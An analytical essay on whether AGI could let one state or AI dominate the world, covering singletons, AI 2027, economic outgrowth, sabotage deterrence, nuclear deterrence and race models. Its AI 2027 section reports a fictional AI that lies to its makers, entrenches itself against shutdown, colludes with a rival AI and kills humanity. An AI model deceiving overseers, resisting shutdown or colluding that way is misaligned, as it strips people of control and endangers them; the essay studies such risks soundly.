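In RAND's scenario The New '90s, the United States builds AGI first and decides who may use it, but other states keep their governments and armies. Some writers on superintelligence argue that the first actor to build it could go much further if its AI improved fast enough, overruling every other government and stopping any of them from catching up. Anarchy among states would then give way to a single authority, as it did in ancient China.

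### The singleton

The usual name for this outcome is "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it would effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. Sovereign states now claim that control. National governments might still exist under a singleton, but none would be sovereign because each would be subject to a higher authority.

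A world government is only one kind of singleton. Bostrom's other examples include a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code so widely accepted and enforced that everyone acts on it. A singleton could contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine might even rule almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background conditions such as a ban on war.

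According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. Russell wanted a world government after 1945 for much the same reason. The drawback is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". At present, people can leave a badly run state, other states can overtake it, and it can copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would have no outside world to correct it, and with good enough surveillance it might last indefinitely.

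Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. The period since 1945 fits this trend less well, because the number of independent states has more than doubled.

His other argument, which does not depend on the trend, is that a breakthrough in AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines this as technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Whether one actor gains such an advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it takes days, a rival six months behind has no time to respond, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably get there at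 about the same time.

An actor with such an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world with them, although its small stock of bombs would probably not have been enough. Governments hold back because conquest takes lives and money, because their own citizens object, or because they are unsure how large their lead is. An AI acting on its own might not have these reasons for restraint.

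### Why a state might try to rule the others

Offensive realism, a theory associated with John Mearsheimer, gives a reason to expect that some government would use the advantage. Realists generally hold that states under anarchy must seek power for their own security, and offensive realism adds that a great power is safest when it has as much power as it can get. Mearsheimer still thought it was practically impossible for a state to rule the whole world unless it had clear nuclear superiority, because armies have such difficulty crossing oceans and holding distant continents.

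In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, Tinnirello applies offensive realism to AI and argues that AI could make global hegemony possible after all, and so turn anarchy into hierarchy. This creates a problem for proposals such as Bostrom's principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A government that followed the principle would have to trust its rivals to follow it too, and under anarchy it has no good reason to trust them.

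The argument better explains why an actor would try to dominate than why it would succeed. If insecurity drives states to seek power, it also drives them to unite against any state that is about to become unbeatable. To dominate the world, an actor would have to get far ahead too quickly or secretly for the others to stop it.

### The two endings of "AI 2027"

The best-known story of such a race is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligence by December. The scenario shows how a small lead could become decisive once research is automated. In September, OpenBrain's AIs make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so its lead of about two months over its Chinese rival, DeepCent, equals more than eight years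 of ordinary research.

OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their AI has been lying to them, and the story splits according to whether the company slows down.

In the race ending, neither country wins. The US government uses the AI throughout the armed forces and in policymaking, and the AI soon has so much influence over officials that they are very unlikely to shut it down. The American and Chinese superintelligences negotiate a peace between the two countries that really serves the machines, and a jointly designed successor takes over from both. Presidents and ministers stay in office but no longer decide anything important, so the two states lose their authority well before they cease to exist. In 2030, once there are enough robots to run the economy, the AI kills humanity with a biological weapon.

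In the slowdown ending, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to an AI design that is easier to monitor. This produces a superintelligence that obeys a committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials. By then China also has a superintelligence, but it is weaker and has its own aims. It agrees to cooperate in return for resources in deep space. Countries later join a highly federal world government that carries the United Nations' name but is under American control.

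The state system ends in both versions, including the one that turns out well for most people, though that ending's focus on prosperity and space travel makes this easy to miss. In its list of lessons, *AI 2027* warns that whoever fully controls such AIs could keep power without having to answer to the law, the public or even former allies. The committee uses its power fairly kindly, but nobody outside it could have made it do so. The two endings aren't independent evidence for a singleton, because they share the same story up to the autumn of 2027 and the same very rapid progress.

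Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised the scenario's timing more than its mechanism. Even at publication, *AI 2027* was faster than most of them expected, as their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved back towards earlier dates. By August 2026 the group judged that AI was advancing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

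Two other changes in that August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), matter more for dominance. The group's model now allows for the time needed to retrain an AI after each improvement in methods, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely and gives rivals more time to respond. China also had not merged its leading AI projects or given overriding priority to computing power, both of which it does by mid-2026 in the scenario. The best Chinese models were still only about four months behind on a broad index of capabilities, although the group suspected the true gap was larger.

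The group also published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario of what it thinks should happen. In their introduction to it, Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spreads its power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for an agreement among all the major powers, under which companies in several countries would advance slowly and safely. The scenario is a recommendation and does not show that the group now expects a deal. But it gives states a large role, because only governments could make and enforce such an agreement.

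### How one economy could outgrow the rest

A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage without threatening anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could become richer than all the others combined, and then many times richer. He sets aside whether the other countries would go to war to prevent this.

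Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, and when two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays the same. Davidson expects AGI to change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got larger, so a bigger country would grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

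Suppose the leading country's output is 1 and the follower's is 0.8. If both grow at 10 per cent a year, the leader's output will always be 1.25 times the follower's. If output Y instead grows according to dY/dt = 0.1Y², the growth rate is 0.1Y, so the leader starts at 10 per cent a year and the follower at 8 per cent, and both rates rise as output grows. A country with starting output Y₀ then has an output of Y₀/(1 − 0.1Y₀t) after t years.

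| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 9.9 | 100.0 | 3.85 | 26 |

After nine years the leader has more than three times the follower's output, and the ratio keeps rising. Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite in the tenth year. Real output can't be infinite, so the formula can only describe the period before a shortage of energy, land or materials slows growth.

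The follower is always exactly two and a half years behind the leader. Its output after nine years, 2.86, equals the leader's after six and a half. The ratio between their outputs widens only because the leader's growth rate keeps rising. If both economies eventually reach the same maximum output, the follower will get there two and a half years later and the two will be equal again. Faster growth therefore gives the leader a temporary opportunity, and lasting dominance depends on what it does in that time.

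Davidson argues that a leading country could make its dominance last by expanding into space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of the world's output might claim a similar share of the solar system's resources, and it would keep them after other countries caught up technologically. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources, since its rivals would see the attempt coming.

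The example also treats each country as isolated from the others. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the remaining three quarters traded as a single bloc, the bloc would outgrow the United States under the same equation. A leader must therefore start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a country could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

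No country makes everything it needs. For instance, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of the world's output would still be ahead afterwards, and just threatening to end trade might win it favourable terms.

Davidson is most troubled by the objection that technology would diffuse, or spread from its first developers to others. Copying is easier than inventing, which is one reason Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. Physical production would also be spread across countries. If American AI taught German workers to build robots in existing German factories, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from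 making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI might also try to block diffusion.

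American policy has been much less disciplined, as the 2025 reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip showed. A commenter replying to Davidson on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrets will be much easier to keep once AIs do the research, because no human employee will know anything worth stealing. That may be true eventually, but in August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, so rivals may be able to steal a good deal before AIs take over the research.

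Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry about one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together. The risk would be smaller within a single country because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

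Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, a case that RAND's eight scenarios omit. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion worth of machines and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. If they doubled once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion worth after the same nine months. He thinks the company would be unlikely to succeed, but finds its success "surprisingly plausible", and has since become somewhat less sceptical about the speed. The government would also have to leave the company alone throughout, and Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests that the government would not.

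### Why AGI might not turn into power

In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: faster growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and the political effects that follow. He finds that all five could work in complicated ways and discusses limits on each, which gives readers a reason to doubt scenarios in which the winner of the race automatically rules.

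Some of these effects could harm the country that builds AGI. Losing control of the technology could cripple that country first. Political effects could also weaken it, for example if mass unemployment turned its citizens against the government. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society, and advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. China could make similar plans. According to the report, AGI might also emerge without a clear threshold, in which case a government might not know whether it had won or lost.

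Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also predicts that AGI will be less revolutionary than its capabilities suggest. AGI would make better and certainly faster decisions than people, but existing political and military realities, such as the need for ships to carry out an invasion, would limit what a government gained from them.

History gives some support to this view. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's economic rise during earlier industrial revolutions depended more on how widely it used general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across its economy than on whether it dominated the most important new industries, which is the common explanation. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States, with its broader base of mechanical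 engineers, spread machine tools and standardised production further and became the leading economy. A century later Japan dominated important parts of the electronics industry but did not overtake the United States, which made wider use of computers.

Ding uses "diffusion" to mean a technology's spread within a country, whereas Davidson is concerned with its spread between countries. A singleton could be prevented by rivals copying the leader's AI, or by the leader taking decades to get the full benefit of it at home. Ding's evidence suggests that a state with many skilled engineers and adaptable companies would have an advantage over one that merely reached AGI a few months earlier. China is not necessarily such a state. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* doubts that it has a clear advantage in putting AI to use, despite Beijing's emphasis on doing so.

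These cases are few and may not apply to superintelligence. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity partly because people had to learn new skills and managers had to redesign the work. A superintelligent AI could do much of that itself, and copies of it could start work in thousands of companies at once, though it would still have to wait for buildings, power stations and permits. Ding's history is strong evidence against sudden dominance if AGI turns out to be like electricity, but much weaker evidence if AGI can also replace the engineers.

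Another objection is that even a large lead in computing power may give an AI only slightly more foresight than its rivals. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) defines decisive strategic advantage more strictly, as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent. This requires an AI to predict its opponents and its surroundings, and for many problems the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each additional step of foresight takes ten times as much computing, an AI with ten times its rival's computing power can see only one step further. Takahashi concludes that an AI would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other to be sure of not being outwitted. Improving its hardware would also require physical experiments, which take time however fast the AI can compute.

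But an actor can win a war without having an answer to every move, so Takahashi's standard is probably too strict for judging whether one state could subdue the rest. He also assumes that inventions spread at a constant rate and that imbalances of power eventually even out, which makes a singleton less likely in his analysis. He still allows that an actor that got far ahead by chance might make its lead permanent before the others caught up.

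### Dominance that leaves other states standing

Nuclear weapons could protect weaker states even from a country with far better AI. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if deterrence holds, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. Nuclear warheads are old and fairly simple. Many are on submarines that are hard to find, and the weapons are not connected to networks that an AI could hack. Experts disagree about whether AI could eventually defeat such forces. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even superintelligence would struggle to do so, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues the opposite.

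Nuclear deterrence would leave the AGI power a great deal of freedom. Goldstein and Salib expect that power to win proxy wars, because a nuclear state will not risk destruction over a distant conflict. If China won the race, they suggest, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The United States would remain a sovereign state but lose the ability to police the globe.

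Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Some others rely on an ally's promise to use them, and that promise would be less believable if the ally faced a country with overwhelming conventional power. Nuclear weapons also don't help much against a country that gains dominance through economic growth. No government could credibly threaten a suicidal nuclear war because another country's economy was growing too fast, although the threat might be credible if that country began to claim the solar system.

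The AGI power that Goldstein and Salib describe is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because it cannot remove the threat from other countries' missiles or decide how those countries tax their people. A country that produced 99 per cent of the world's output might not be one either. Small states survive today beside neighbours with hundreds of times their output, partly because the neighbours have little to gain by annexing them. In a world with such a dominant country, other countries' independence would depend on its restraint, and might last as long as it had no use for their territory.

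A dominant state becomes a singleton when no other government can refuse it anything important. It would have to be able to disarm the other nuclear powers, or at least make their weapons useless, and prevent anyone from building a rival AI. It would also have to keep these abilities when its leaders changed. Outgrowing the rest of the world would make all of this easier, but the government would still have to choose to take these steps, and other states would have some time to respond before it did.

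## Two great powers race, sabotage and deter each other

A rival could respond by wrecking the leading AI project before it succeeded. If the United States and China could both do this, perhaps neither would ever gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the state system would survive. But one of them could also win outright, or both could rush to build an AI that nobody could control. Most other states might survive a war between the two, although a large nuclear exchange would put even that in doubt.

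### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known plan for a stable contest is "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could design new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might even disarm its nuclear rivals. Even if it promised not to, nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. The rivals would be in just as much danger if the AI's makers lost control of it. They therefore have a strong reason to act before the project is finished.

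Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Sabotage ranges from covertly spoiling a training run to destroying data centres. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors.

Suppose American spies learn that a Chinese laboratory is about to start such a project. Washington warns Beijing to stop and spoils a minor training run to show that it can do worse. China could protect its data centres better, but this would take time and money away from research and would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. China can make the same threats against American projects, so both governments may prefer to develop AI more slowly and where the other can see it. Inspections could later replace spying. Hendrycks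 and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare the scheme with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, because it works by preemption rather than retaliation. They hope it would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

Such a standoff would keep the international system anarchic. Two sovereign states would each have something close to a veto over the other's most important technology, with no international authority above them like the one the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy.

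### What the standoff needs

Each government has to know roughly how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that this is harder than the plan allows for. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, and a better algorithm may leave no outward sign. A government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race towards superintelligence dangerous, and that their transparency proposals would improve visibility. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would work before those proposals take effect.

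There must also be enough time to act. In *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis accepts the basic strategic picture but doubts that the scheme would be stable, and worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier limits if it turned out to be faster. The AI Futures Project's revised model has a slower takeoff, which supports them, though it is only a forecast.

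Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has another advantage, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI improves gradually, so a state could advance without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

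The scheme also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. They are vulnerable now because the data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily and the companies' security is poor. To keep them that way, according to IAPS, governments would put data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage killed fewer people, and would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could look inside. Weak security has a serious drawback, because it lets in criminals as well as rival governments, and stolen models are one of the ways that AGI spreads in RAND's Wild Frontier.

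Hendrycks and Khoja argue that victims need not know who attacked them, since the prospect of losing a project deters them whoever the saboteur is. But sabotage is also meant to send a message, and an unexplained fire at a data centre conveys very little. American officials might take it for an accident, or blame China for something Russia did. Russia has a weaker AI industry than China, so it may have more reason to sabotage those of other countries.

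The threat might also fail to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues point out that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or a rival destroys it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat could still slow the project and steer it towards less risky methods. If the state kept going anyway, they say, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps", a vague phrase that would have to cover war.

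In the IAPS review, Oscar Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Chinese sabotage would set American AI back by at least six months, and then 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of success. They also imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the path most likely to end in war. These are one analyst's guesses, but they make dangerous failure about two-thirds as likely as success.

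### Fearon's case that the nuclear revolution would survive

All this assumes that the loser of the race would be helpless. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes that in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Like Goldstein and Salib, he thinks nuclear deterrence would hold, and he explains in more detail than they do why it would be so hard to defeat.

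Fearon starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons can destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army. A small nuclear state can therefore be safe from a much larger one. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the US population, yet invading it would be extremely dangerous. Fearon compares a pre-nuclear war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker, so a state with a huge AI-driven economy would still not be able to conquer a nuclear state.

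To escape this, an AGI power would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, without a realistic test. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the plan would work only 37 per cent of the time. Backups would improve the odds, but the defender could add decoys or choose its launchers' routes by coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict.

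A nuclear state could get around a missile shield by smuggling small warheads into the other country beforehand or sending them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but he regards near-universal mind control as fanciful.

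He concludes that reaching AGI second would not be disastrous enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He is more worried that AGI could help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and that it could make propaganda so effective that societies could no longer act together. These dangers would weaken states rather than make one of them dominant. The great powers would share an interest in limiting the weapons, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

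*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that Fearon is too quick to set superintelligence aside on the grounds that nobody can say what it would be like. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. The paper also points out that an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. This second objection is more damaging because, even if Fearon is entirely right about the weapons, peace still depends on leaders believing him.

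### For and against racing

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues in the same volume as Fearon that a faster race to AGI could be safer. She thinks states blunder into conflict when they are unsure what their rivals can do, so the long period before AGI is the most dangerous. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came sooner, and governments could follow its progress from published tests and the amount of computing each developer used, the uncertainty about rivals would end earlier. Leaders could then use AGI to forecast how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade.

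The argument depends heavily on that openness. Kreps concedes that a state hoping for a temporary edge may prefer secrecy, and a race gives it more reason to be secretive. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, a faster race would remove less uncertainty, and there is less time to spare for safety.

Another contributor, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, thinks speed is the problem. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. By 2025, companies that had sometimes held models back for many months were giving outside testers a few days or weeks.

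In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two main premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But they argue that rivals would then understand it too, and would have strong reason to attack the project. The racing state is safe from attack only if its rivals don't see the danger, if it can hide an enormous building programme, or if its rivals expect to win the race themselves. If they do expect to win, the racing state's own victory is far from assured.

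A country that won the race could lose control of its AI, and an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat that country's own. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower the country's courts and legislature. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that an American victory would preserve the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman show that a race is dangerous, but a government might still think holding back alone is more dangerous. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead. To avoid this result, they treat the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's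 dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, so inspections would not need to be perfect. But the numbers are invented, and if holding back together were only slightly better than racing alone, each state would need much more trust in its rival.

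Inspectors would also have to check for a superintelligence project without learning military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose theory of arms control Katzke and Futerman use, place AI in a "dead zone" for treaties because its military and civilian uses look alike and are mixed throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That seems optimistic, because the leading companies of 2026 develop their strongest models as part of their ordinary business.

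Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, divide the dangers of a race into being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. They have doubts about the danger of war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. A race would also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

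Rendall and colleagues also question whether there is a race at all. So far they see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing for world dominance. They attribute much of the talk of a race to American technology companies that stand to gain from it. China might still start racing if it came to believe that the United States was doing so.

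### A game of racing and pausing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries. A pausing state develops AI more slowly, but its AI is always safe.

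A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. With W = 1, the winner takes everything. Losing control is worth −C to each state, so C = 4 means that the disaster is four times as bad as a safe win is good. Two equally capable states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both race or neither does. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent under the model's lower level of technological uncertainty. The table gives one state's average payoff for three values of C.

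| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both states would be better off if both paused. When C is 4, a state does best by doing the same as its rival. When C is 10, it does better by pausing, even if its rival races.

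In the formulas for the exact thresholds, s is the chance that a racing state's AI is safe (0.85), L is a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice (0.5), and B is the speed gained by racing (1.5). A state should pause when its rival pauses if C is at least W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)L/(1 − s) − 1, or about 1.6. It should pause even when its rival races if C is at least sW(eᴮ − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1, or about 8.9.

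Roussel and colleagues call the situation "Preemption" below the lower threshold, "Trust" between the two thresholds and "Safe Harmony" above both. A fourth situation, "Subversion", appears when one state is ahead. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. The leader should then pause whatever the follower does, but the follower should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If C were 4, the follower would pause too. A large lead can therefore make a pause easier or harder, depending on how much the follower fears losing control.

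Between equal states, a change in perceived risk matters even when it crosses no threshold. At a C of 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will. At a C of 4, it needs to be only 31 per cent sure. An alarming accident could thus make an agreement possible between governments that still distrust each other. A smaller prize would also make agreement easier. If W fell to 0.7, the thresholds would drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

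The upper threshold is so high because a state achieves little by pausing alone. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent when both states race and still about 12 per cent when one pauses, since the other will probably win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that waiting does not reduce the danger at all. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of acting, π the chance of disarming the enemy and D the damage from retaliation, so a larger D makes a strike less attractive. In the AGI race, D drops out because the rival's AI could cause the same disaster. On that assumption, even extreme fear would not make a state stop alone, though it could still make an agreement to stop together worthwhile.

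Philip Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), offers less hope of cooperation. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat sabotage mainly as a threat that keeps both sides cautious, but in Root's game both sides carry it out. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes matters worse. Surprisingly, so does repeating the game, although repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Although the models start from different games, in both the best reason for restraint is a danger the two states share.

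Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear this danger. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the AI safety institutes founded since. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks losing control would be several times worse than winning would be good. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

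The paper's version of a pause is also unusually optimistic, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence, but safely. If W is 1, that state takes everything, so the best outcome in the table is an even chance for each state to dominate. A pause could save humanity from a runaway AI and still end the state system, unless the two governments also agreed to share the superintelligence or not to build it.

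### Simulated crises

Exercises replace the model's rational states with people who must argue about what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called "Two Moonshots". Participants advised the American president under a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

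Participants disagreed over whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. In Roussel's model, these are disagreements about W and C. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a claim to have built AGI was true.

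In "Intelligence Rising", a role-playing game developed by researchers including Shahar Avin of Cambridge, people play more of the actors. Teams represent governments and technology companies and make decisions over several simulated years as AI improves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games that facilitators ran over four years. In these games, races were destabilising and cybersecurity often mattered a great deal. International agreements emerged repeatedly but were hard to sustain.

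Exercises like these are good for finding out what officials don't know and which institutions they would need in a crisis, but they are poor evidence of how likely a war or an agreement is. The designers decide what the crisis will be and how fast AI improves, and players don't suffer the real consequences of the risks they take. Even the 43 games are not independent tests, because they share similar rules and the lessons come from the facilitators' own impressions. In Two Moonshots everyone was on the American side, so it can't show how Chinese officials would respond to the policies the participants recommended.

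### The talks between Trump and Xi

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without explaining them, while China stressed human control of AI in its account. According to Voice of America, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

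The incident channel may be the most useful result. A government that had just lost a data centre could use it to ask whether the cause was an attack, an accident or a runaway AI before deciding how to respond. But neither side has announced inspections or any limit on building superintelligence, so each still has to rely on spies to find out what the other is doing.

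## States that lose the capacity to govern or stop needing their citizens

A country can keep its borders and its seat at the United Nations while its government changes completely. AI might leave a government too weak to govern, or so strong that it no longer needs its citizens. Either change could happen slowly, without a war or a race between great powers.

### The narrow corridor

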